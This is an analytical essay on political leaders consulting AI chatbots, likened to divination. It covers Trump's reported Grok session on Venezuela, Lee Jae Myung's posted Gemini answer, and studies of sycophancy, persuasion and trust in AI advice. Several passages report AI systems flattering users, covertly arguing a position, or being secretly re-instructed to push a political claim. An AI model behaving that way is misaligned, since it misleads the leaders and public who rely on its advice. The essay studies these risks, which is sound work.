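They also built a computer simulation of how such beliefs could last, in which a method works 10% of the time. Each person starts with some belief in the method, then learns from other people's stories, from watching what they do and from personal experience. The average estimate of its success rate settled at 11% when the initial belief was weak and 34% when it was strong. Underreporting failures also raised the estimates.

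Suppose someone begins as confident as if she had seen 20 successes and one failure. She then sees 100 real cases, of which ten succeed. Her estimate is now 30 successes in 121 cases, or about 25%. Her children don't inherit her experience and start with the same strong belief she did, so the evidence never builds up enough to remove it.

People in the simulation can also misread each other's actions. A sick man who values a cure at 20 times the price of a sacrifice should try it if he thinks it has more than a 5% chance of working. A neighbour who sees him make the sacrifice may assume he is nearly certain it will work. This effect was modest, since the average estimate stayed between 9% and 15% when Hong and Henrich varied the benefit from 5 to 20 times the cost. The simulation shows that people who learn sensibly can collectively overrate a method, though not how much each of these influences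 mattered in any real society.

### When the adviser is often right

Unlike a bone or a fowl, an AI system gets many of its answers right. A leader who consults one for information will often get it, and can come to trust the system because of its record.

Forecasting allows a fairly direct comparison between AI and human experts, because events eventually settle each question. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a test that includes political and economic questions. The human experts were "superforecasters", people selected for their accurate records. The institute measured the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, adjusted for difficulty. On this scale, 0 is perfect and someone who always said 50% would score about 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. This is roughly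 the difference between assigning a probability of 72% and one of 68% to what then happened.

The institute estimated that, if the trend continued, models would match top human forecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so a leader who asks one about next month's election may well get a forecast about as good as a top human forecaster's.

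This trust can spread to questions that the model answers less reliably, just as a Nuosu diviner's correct guess about a headache makes his diagnosis of a ghost more credible. Suppose a minister's staff ask a model 200 questions a month. For 190 of them, such as the size of a budget or the terms of a treaty, it is right 95% of the time. For the other ten, which are about how a rival government will react to something, it is right 60% of the time. The model is right 93% of the time overall, and a minister who goes by that figure will be much too confident in its answers about the rival. Both kinds of answer are equally fluent, so the minister can't tell from the style which are less reliable.

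The staff could keep a separate record for the ten, but they would need about 190 settled cases to reliably tell 60% accuracy from a coin toss, which would take more than a year and a half. Some questions never settle. If the government follows the model's advice to impose sanctions, for example, nobody will find out what talks would have achieved.

Selective reporting can distort a model's reputation in either direction. Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination* applies Hong and Henrich's findings to machine predictions, and points out that companies have an incentive to play down their systems' mistakes. But people also like to retell a chatbot's blunders. If a model is right 90% of the time, and people pass on every error and only one in nine successes, it will seem to be right only half the time. A leader who has seen the company's figures and a public that has mostly heard about the blunders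 could disagree sharply about how much weight the model's advice deserves.

A model also appears detached, since it has no land to gain and no career at court. But this appearance can mislead, because a sycophantic model may fit its answer to what the leader seems to want, which a poisoned fowl can't do. Someone who trusts the model because it has answered neutral questions well may not notice.

Boyer warns in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* that politicians who say they are following the science use it as people use an oracle, to avoid responsibility and make a choice look inevitable. A leader could do the same with an accurate model. The model might correctly forecast that higher interest rates will eliminate 200,000 jobs and lower inflation by two points, but its accuracy would be no reason to trust it on whether the lower inflation is worth the lost jobs.

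## What heads of government have asked AI systems

News organizations have reported in some detail on three leaders who consulted chatbots about their work. Donald Trump consulted one in private before a military operation. Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published a chatbot's answer during a political argument. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told a newspaper that he uses chatbots for second opinions.

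### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

In December 2025, Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office and reportedly spent hours asking questions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile in TIME magazine, bases this account on an official who was present. Trump asked about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the operation the following month, and celebrations broke out in the streets. Officials told TIME that he "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

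Many outlets repeated this story, but all got it from TIME. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the sources are anonymous and that TIME printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Trump himself has said very little. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do", and when they asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." The meeting probably took place much as TIME described it, but the wording of the question and the answer depends on one person's memory.

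The answer's influence on the raid is also only alleged. As far as anyone has reported, Trump asked for a forecast, not a recommendation, though an optimistic forecast can encourage someone to act. AFP noted in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he met Musk, but this doesn't show that he had decided to seize Maduro.

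The reported question fits plain information better than any of the four functions, because later events could settle it. The answer was not very informative, though. Venezuela has about 28 million people, so if only 5% had celebrated, that would still have been 1.4 million people, and the forecast would have been right even if most of the others were furious. The forecast resembles the Nuosu diviner's guess that a client owned red clothes. A forecast of whether the Venezuelan army would resist would have been a better test of Grok.

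Musk was present, so much of the session may simply have been him showing off his product to a powerful customer, who enjoyed asking it about himself.

### What private consultation rules out

When the raid took place, the public did not know that Trump had asked Grok anything. A source that nobody knows about can't make a decision more acceptable or be blamed for it. Nor can it bring rivals together, since they can't agree to follow an answer that only one of them has heard. A secret consultation can still provide information or randomize a decision, but nobody has reported that Trump asked Grok to choose between options at random.

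The people in the room are an exception. If one of Trump's officials had doubted that Venezuelans would welcome the raid, Grok's answer might have won that official over and so made the decision legitimate in their eyes. Testimony from the others present could show whether this happened. A private answer can also calm the leader's own doubts.

Consulting an AI can't have these effects while it stays secret, but a leader can later publish the answers he likes, or save a favourable one to use as an excuse if the decision goes badly.

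Trump's consultation became public ten months later and brought him more blame. Two members of Congress treated it as misconduct in itself.

### The dispute over the records

In a letter dated 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, told Trump that he had to preserve his conversations with chatbots (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The demand covered questions that the president, his staff and his advisers had put to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity, and the answers they received.

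American law defines presidential records as documentary materials that the president or his close staff create or receive in activities related to his official duties. The United States owns these records, so the president may not treat them as private. A question about capturing a foreign head of state seems to fit the definition easily, but one about how history will remember Trump is harder to classify. It would also matter whose account he used, because if Musk lent him a phone, the only log might be in Musk's account or on xAI's servers.

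A White House official replied that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, but did not say whether the White House thinks the law covers chatbot conversations. The headline of Dille (2026), *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, is worded more cautiously than the letter.

Raskin and Garcia's first of three reasons for concern is that Trump consulted Grok "but not Congress" and relied on a technology that makes mistakes and is easy to manipulate. These are separate complaints, because if Trump needed permission from Congress to attack Venezuela, he needed it whether he consulted a chatbot or an ambassador.

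As evidence of mistakes, the letter describes an intelligence report, first covered by CNN, which alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military was preparing to intercept the ship, but before anyone boarded it, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The influence of AI is much easier to trace here than in the Venezuelan case, because the chatbot's false answer went into a report that led to the military's preparations. The case also shows that a chatbot can affect a president's choices without the president asking it anything.

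The letter is less careful about an American strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. It quotes a news report that blamed the strike partly on "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology", and later raises the possibility that the military acted on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", although military AI includes much more than chatbots. As AFP noted, neither episode shows that Grok was involved.

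The second concern is secrecy. Anyone who could read Trump's question in December would have learned that he was thinking about capturing Maduro. That knowledge was valuable, since prosecutors have charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's fall. The Athenians hid their options even from the priestess at Delphi by sealing them in jugs, but a chatbot can't forecast how Venezuelans will react unless the user mentions Venezuela.

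Their third concern is that outsiders could steer the advice. The letter mentions Musk's past changes to Grok's answers and his business interests in China, an ally of Maduro.

The two Democrats asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of POLITICO's reporting, they also wanted the White House's rules for keeping AI records and its contracts with chatbot companies. The contracts could be as useful as the conversations, because they might state how long a company keeps chat logs and who may read them.

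Even if the White House preserves everything, the Presidential Records Act generally lets the public request a president's records only five years after he leaves office, which for Trump's second term means 2034. Congress can seek them earlier. Leaders who expect their logs to become public may word their questions for future readers, which would make the logs a worse guide to what they wanted to know.

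### Lee Jae Myung and Gemini

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's President Lee posted an answer from Google's chatbot on X under the title "I asked Gemini". He had asked whether the heads of two new agencies could attend cabinet meetings. The agencies, a Prosecution Service and a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, had replaced the prosecutors' office on 2 October. The answer called the argument against their attendance "sophistry" that denied the president's legal power to supervise the executive.

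The critics mainly worried about political influence over criminal investigations. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, gives their case. In the 25 years from 2000, no prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting, and the national police chief had attended only three times. Lee replied in his post that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard agencies all attended, and that he would not direct individual investigations.

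Lee had been telling agencies to send their heads to cabinet meetings since late 2025, long before he posted the answer, and the head of the new investigation agency had already attended one and taken notes on his remarks. The answer could have persuaded him to keep the practice, but it can't have given him the idea.

The president's office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes criticism that he had cited a private company's AI where an official legal review was needed. The office's account may well be true, but it doesn't explain why he published the chatbot's words. If he only needed to show that the law put the agencies under his authority, he could have posted the law. Posting the chatbot's answer let him show an apparent outsider calling his critics'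 argument sophistry. Of the three leaders' cases, this is the clearest attempt at legitimation, and it closely resembles a ruler publishing a good omen.

The attempt went badly, at least among people who were already paying attention. Opposition politicians mocked Lee for asking a chatbot about affairs of state, and a civic group friendly to the governing party said that his power to supervise the agencies did not justify having the agency heads in the room. He had also weakened his case in April by telling Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini's answers sometimes missed the question. Nobody seems to have measured whether the post changed ordinary voters' minds.

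His opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, was warned that this use of the president's supervisory power could threaten the agencies' political neutrality, and she accused Lee of framing his question to get the reply he wanted. Lee had asked whether such officials could attend. The Chosun Ilbo asked whether the practice was right, and Gemini answered that these officials were not, in principle, among those who attend. Some of the disagreement came from the difference between the questions, because a president can be free to invite someone it would be unwise to invite. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that the argument soon spread to Lee's own suspended criminal trials.

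Both sides could have got favourable answers even with identical wording. Suppose a chatbot's answers favour the president 70% of the time and the opposition 30%, and each side asks twice and publishes a favourable answer if it gets one. The president will have something to publish 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²) and the opposition 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), so the public will see one answer for each side in about 46% of such disputes. The figure would be the same if the chatbot favoured the opposition 70% of the time, so the public can't tell from two competing screenshots which way the chatbot leans.

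Gemini did nothing to settle the quarrel, because the two sides had not agreed on a question or promised to accept the answer. There is also little sign that Lee was shifting blame, since he defended the practice in his own name and said he was correcting a mistaken custom.

### Bryson on the president's oracle

AJP, a South Korean news service, covered the dispute under the headline "Can a president consult an AI oracle?" and put five questions to Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its governance. She published her full replies under the same title (Bryson, 2026). One question was whether researching a legal point with a chatbot differs in principle from displaying its answer to win an argument. Bryson replied that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder because, even when an answer names a source, there is no reason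 to think the model produced the answer from it. But readers can still look up the source and see whether it supports the claim.

By this standard, Lee's openness was better than Trump's silence. Na could challenge Lee's answer within days because Lee had published it, while Congress had to ask whether Trump's conversation had even happened. Bryson's standard doesn't fully answer the question, though, because a leader can name his source correctly and still use it to claim more authority than it deserves. Bryson mentioned that when she showed an AI-generated image in a talk, she put the prompt and the name of the system on the slide. If a leader publishes the same details, along with any earlier messages in the conversation, others can test an accusation like Na's by putting the question to the system again, first in the same words and then in neutral ones.

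AJP also asked how anyone can tell whether a president is still in control or is merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson thinks there is no simple way to monitor this. She would rely on the people and institutions that hold a president to account, and she wants them to be stronger where the decisions matter more. She added that a president who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow both the rules for using AI well and the rules for making such decisions well. On this view, Lee needed a proper legal opinion whether or not Gemini was right.

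Bryson has been sceptical of chatbots for years. In 2023 she compared language models to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The comparison fits loaded political questions better than factual ones, since today's models answer many factual questions correctly.

### Kristersson's second opinions

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he uses ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat to get a second opinion. The Italian site Il Blog di Beppe Grillo reports in *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025) that he asks them, for example, what others have done and whether his government should think exactly the opposite. He said colleagues in the government use AI in similar ways. His spokesman said the use was informal and never involved confidential information.

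These are requests for information and for counterarguments. Asking a sycophantic system the second question is sensible because it invites disagreement. But a chatbot can argue against almost any policy on request, so getting a counterargument is little evidence that the policy is wrong. Using two chatbots from different countries is close to what Bryson recommends for hard questions, though he may get less variety than he expects because different models can give similar answers.

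Kristersson has publicly admitted that he consults chatbots, but he did not link any answer to a particular decision, so he can't use the admission to defend a specific tax or deflect blame for one. It can affect his general reputation, but that effect was mixed at best. The tabloid Aftonbladet accused him of having fallen for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis", and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

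### AI systems with a seat in the cabinet

Two governments have gone further and announced formal roles for AI systems. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. That September, the Albanian prime minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised that government tenders would be free of corruption.

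Rama's promise appeals to detachment, because a program has no relatives seeking public contracts. It is plainly meant to make decisions more acceptable to a suspicious public. The Emirati role is advisory, so it could serve almost any of the functions, depending on whether ministers hear the advice in private or cite it afterwards. An announcement shows only what a government wants people to expect. Learning what the systems do would require comparing their recommendations with the contracts and policies that followed.

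### Evidence that would show an effect

A complete log of Trump's session would show what he asked and what Grok answered, but it might not show whether the answer affected his decision. Suppose Grok would have predicted celebrations in 95 of every 100 attempts. If Trump already meant to order the raid, and only a gloomy answer would have stopped him, asking had a 5% chance of changing his decision. If he was inclined against the raid, and a cheerful answer was enough to persuade him, the chance was 95%. The log would look the same in both cases, so investigators would also need to know what he intended before he asked.

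| Evidence | Suggests that the answer mattered | Suggests that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and draft orders from before the consultation | The leader was undecided or had chosen something else | The leader had already approved the plan |
| The full log, with dates | He asked follow-up questions about risks and alternatives | He reworded the question until he liked the answer |
| Messages and orders from the following days | The plan changed, and the leader cited the answer as a reason | The plan went ahead unchanged |
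| Testimony from people who were present | He raised a doubt and dropped it after the answer | He announced his decision before asking |

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. An aide who disliked the raid might exaggerate Grok's role, while one who planned it might play down that role to take the credit. Even if the plan didn't change after Grok answered, the answer might have kept it from being cancelled. Several records made at the time that agree with each other would be much more convincing than one person's memory.

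Logs sometimes become public. New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. His questions show that he wanted information and publicity. Showing that ChatGPT influenced him would also require knowing whether he had already planned to appear on the podcasts it suggested.

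A leader could test how much a chatbot influenced him. Before each of 100 comparable decisions, he would write down what he intended to do and then toss a coin to decide whether to consult the chatbot. If he changed his mind on 10 of the 50 decisions where he consulted it and on 4 of the other 50, the best estimate would be that the chatbot had changed about six decisions, though a difference of that size could be luck.

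## Who controls the decision when the adviser is an AI

Even if investigators could prove that Grok's answer led Trump to order the raid on Venezuela, that would not show who controlled the answer. Trump may have steered it by how he phrased the question, or Musk's company may have built Grok to answer that way. Grok may also have had a bias that nobody at the company intended, or might have answered differently if asked again.

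### Where people can steer a consultation

| Point of control | Cracked bone | Human diviner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the question | The hunter or king who wants the answer | The client, though the diviner can question him and change the subject | The leader or an aide, after hidden instructions from the company |
| Producing the answer | Heat and the structure of the bone | The diviner's judgment, plus any shells or cards | The company's training and instructions, the user's wording and a random draw |
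| Interpreting it | Whoever reads the bone, often the person who asked | The diviner | The leader, or the aide who summarizes it |
| Asking again | Anyone with another bone, unless custom forbids it | A client who can pay, and can hide the first visit | Anyone with access, within seconds |
| Making it public | Whoever was present | The client, the diviner and any witnesses | The leader, and whoever holds the logs |

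Nobody decides how a bone cracks, although Shang diviners influenced it somewhat by carving hollows in the back. Someone who wants a particular answer from a bone has to influence how the question is put or how the cracks are read. A human diviner both produces the answer and interprets it, so a client has to sway him with money or hints. The diviner also has his own interests, such as his fee and his relatives.

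A language model answers in plain words, which leave less to interpret than a crack in an oracle bone, so most of the control comes before the answer. The company trains the model and usually adds instructions that the user can't see, and then the leader asks a question. Bones have no aims, and nobody owns the way they crack. A model need not have aims like a diviner's either, but training gives it tendencies, and its owner can change them overnight for everyone who uses it.

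One way to find out who controls an answer is to change what one party wants and see whether the answer changes. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times whether to impose sanctions. It recommends them 80 times when the president says he likes the idea and 30 times when he says he dislikes it, so his stated opinion shifts the recommendation rate by 50 percentage points. Reversing the order of the options might shift it by 10 points, and adding a line to the company's hidden instructions might shift it by 60. These shifts affect the decision only if the president follows the advice. If he ignores it half the time, the company's new line shifts his decisions by only 30 points.

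### A leader who hears his own opinion

In the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". If she is right, a leader can control the AI's answer without realizing it, and become more confident without learning anything.

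Models tend to side with the user. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the experiments on personal quarrels, also tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them on average. A model that answered at random would also clear about half the posters, so this figure alone can't separate flattery from plain error. That would require also testing the models on a matching set of posts in which the forum had cleared the poster.

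Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this agreeableness changes what people do. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet among participants who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot made more similar choices than those who decided without it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push participants' choices further apart.

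A one-sided answer can still change someone's mind if she has already thought of most of the arguments for her side. Suppose a minister who favours a tax cut gets five arguments for it and three against. If she had already thought of four of the five and none of the three, she learns one new reason to go ahead and three not to.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones about quarrels. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering model with no advice at all. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than none. The effect on a leader therefore depends largely on whom the chatbot replaces. A president who asks it instead of an official who would have objected misses that objection, but a dictator whose ministers are afraid to disagree may hear three arguments against his plan that nobody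 else would have mentioned.

The experiments also differ on whether people like being flattered. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated a flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be even more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as current products give them. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

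Wording can also change an answer without flattery, as Lee and his critics found with Gemini. A leader can give a sycophantic model less to agree with by keeping his opinion out of the question, but this is harder for a president than for a participant in an experiment. A president's opinions are widely reported in the news that models learn from, and his question may reveal his plans, as Trump's did.

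Yarhi-Milo's warning is therefore well supported as a description of what models write. It is less certain whether such writing makes leaders worse at deciding, and the best experiment so far suggests that ordinary users end up slightly less attached to their first idea.

### What the company can change

A company can change a model's answers for every user at once by rewriting the model's hidden instructions. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. People noticed because the replies were so far off topic. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made Grok slightly more favorable toward one country's government when someone asked about it.

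Experiments confirm that instructions can do this. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be more sycophantic, its preference for supporting arguments rose from 29 points to 59. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations and found that models with opposite stances moved people's opinions in opposite directions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructions can also reduce a slant.

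A leader can come under this kind of influence without asking for advice. Fortune's *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think* (2024) describes a Cornell University experiment in which people wrote an essay with an AI assistant that had a hidden viewpoint, and their own views shifted towards it. The models of that time are long out of date, but a speechwriter who accepts an assistant's phrases may still pass its viewpoint on to the leader who reads them out.

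Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that giving everyone access to the best models would not remove this power, because the supplier could still decide which positions its models will argue for. Two rival governments might pay for the same system and both be at a disadvantage on any question where the supplier had a stake.

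OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how their models should treat users. OpenAI's Model Spec includes honesty and respect for human agency among its values, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells it not to manipulate people. These rules give outsiders a standard to hold the companies to. But a model can be slanted without manipulating anyone, for instance if its training text covered one side of a dispute better than the other. The companies also write the rules and can change them.

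Governments can in turn pressure the companies. In July 2025 Trump issued an order requiring AI systems sold to the US government to be "free from top-down ideological bias". Social Science Space's *It’s Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) finds the order contradictory because it also dictates how models should discuss diversity programmes. A president can therefore use a purchasing rule to influence an AI adviser's answers before he consults it.

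An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that presidents will eventually use a dedicated "Presidential Model". If the White House wrote that model's instructions, some control over the answers would shift from the company that built it to the president's staff, who have their own careers to consider.

### How far a model can move a leader

The more persuasive a model is, the more it or its company could achieve by slanting its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasiveness in text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who chose the issues they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight paid hours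 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In a separate test with real money, a model increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as did canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

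The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The number of claims predicted how much the models persuaded participants, but the claims' accuracy mattered little, and participants were almost no more likely to feel misled when more of the claims were false.

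These models argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, so the results mostly measure the influence of whoever writes the instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* comes closer to measuring a model's own influence. Conversations with the model shifted people's opinions even when the researchers had not told it to persuade anyone, and the shift was larger among people who had disagreed with it at the start. A tendency that nobody chose could therefore change a user's opinion, though this is very different from a model pursuing a plan.

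The effects may be much smaller outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned some of their 3,160 participants to a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. They conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not carried over to the real world.

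That defence is weaker for a leader who asks for advice. Most voters never ask a chatbot to argue with them about tariffs, but a president who types "Should I raise tariffs?" has started the conversation. A finance minister would also ask a secretly slanted chatbot about economic policy many times a day, as few ordinary users would.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about an election next year, but the effect would only have to last overnight to influence an order that a president signs the next morning.

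Leaders also differ from the participants in ways that protect them. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so an aide the president has trusted for twenty years might do better than the debaters did. Leaders also have staff who can check claims, but checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours, and a leader in a hurry may not wait.

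People may also put up less resistance to a machine. A president who interrupts his ministers, for example, may read a chatbot's answer to the end. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which a model argued against participants' opinions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that an AI label did not change how persuasive written messages were, but readers cannot argue back to a written message.

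On this evidence, an AI model could sway an undecided leader who consulted it alone. It would probably have much less influence on a leader who discussed its answer with well-informed people before acting.

### Answers that nobody chose

A leader may also follow advice that reflects nobody's wishes. Suppose an aide lists several river crossings alphabetically and asks a model to choose one. If the model tends to pick the first option, as Gemma 4 did in Foster's game, alphabetical order could decide the army's route. Divination with a bone could also produce a choice nobody intended, but the model would add a fluent paragraph of reasons.

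People are surprisingly willing to follow advice like this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with a model. One version of the model argued for the right answer half the time, so its advice was no more informative than a coin toss. After each question, the students found out whether the model had been right. On the last question, which they had felt unsure about, the model still moved their confidence about 30 points towards its answer.

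Finding out the answers helped students who had a consistently good or bad adviser. Students who found out the answers followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong model 21% of the time. Those who didn't followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time. They evidently couldn't recognize a bad adviser from its arguments. Leaders are often in the same position, because many of their decisions produce no clear result for years.

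Access to advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They made more mistakes and felt more confident. This could be a serious problem for a ruler, because a chatbot that always has an answer may make waiting look like indecision. Bad omens, by contrast, kept most of Xenophon's army in camp until supplies arrived.

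People don't simply obey, though. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5% of them. About two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. If rejecting wrong advice always led to the right answer, participants were right about 64% of the time:

75 − 20.8 + 9.7 ≈ 64.

The people advised by the AI would have done better to follow it every time. Richer displays of the advice made them follow it more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

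Professionals may do this better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. A leader who is free to reject advice controls the decision, but this freedom improves the decision only if he can tell which advice to reject.

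### Whether a leader who wants cover checks less

A leader who asks a question to get an excuse or an endorsement, rather than to learn something, may prefer not to find out whether the answer is wrong.

Suppose an answer is wrong 20% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer loses a leader 50 points. A check that takes 4 points of effort and catches every error prevents an average loss of 10 points, so it is worth making. But a leader who will go ahead whatever he finds prevents no loss by checking. If the endorsement is worth 10 points to him, and he can't use it once he knows it is wrong, he loses 4 points in effort by checking and an average of 2 in lost endorsements.

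A leader who expects his opponents to check the answer, as Lee's did, has good reason to check it first. The danger is therefore greater when he shows the answer only to colleagues, or keeps it on file in case he needs an excuse.

Officials can also neglect what they know because departing from advice is risky for them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who suffers an extra cost for a mistake if it went against a recommendation. In a simple version, every mistake costs an official 1, and a mistake against the recommendation costs an extra *k*. If he thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *q*, following it costs him *q* on average and departing from it costs (1 − *q*)(1 + *k*). He will depart from it only if

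*q* > (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*).

An official who faces no extra penalty departs from the recommendation whenever he is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If *k* is 3, he departs only when he is more than 80% sure. An official who is 75% sure will then follow advice he thinks is probably wrong, and what he knows about the case will not affect the decision.

None of this is direct evidence about how leaders behave, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who want cover check advice less than people who want information. The closest experiments are those on admitting ignorance. Participants who were paid for accuracy asked for AI advice less often than unpaid participants, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and got more answers right. So people treat advice more carefully when they have a reason to care about the truth. But the unpaid participants were not looking for cover, and even the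 paid ones said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no access to AI.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes workers in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria who checked AI output before using it, especially when they would have to answer for it to someone outside the business. They considered themselves responsible even when AI had contributed to the analysis. These findings are consistent with the idea that people check more when they have no excuse for mistakes, though they rely on the workers' own accounts.

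The cover may also be weak. Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses", but an excuse works only if people accept it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when a decision-maker followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, and they punished the decision-maker about the same in both cases. A leader who skips the check for cover may make a worse decision and still take most of the blame.

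### Rules that could limit each kind of control

A government could fix the wording of a question before anyone puts it to a model. This would stop a leader from rephrasing it until he liked the answer, but it would give more power to whoever drafted it. The Athenians had the same problem with their two tin sheets. Having the leader's supporters and critics draft the question together would help, as long as they could agree on the options.

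Fixed wording doesn't remove arbitrary effects such as a preference for the first option. The Azande checked an answer with a second fowl, and an official could do something similar by asking the question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and accepting an answer only if it was the same both times. A model that picked the first option 90% of the time, whatever it was, would give matching answers in only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the official would soon learn that its advice on that question was worthless. The test would not detect a steady political slant, because a model with one would tend to give the same answer in either order.

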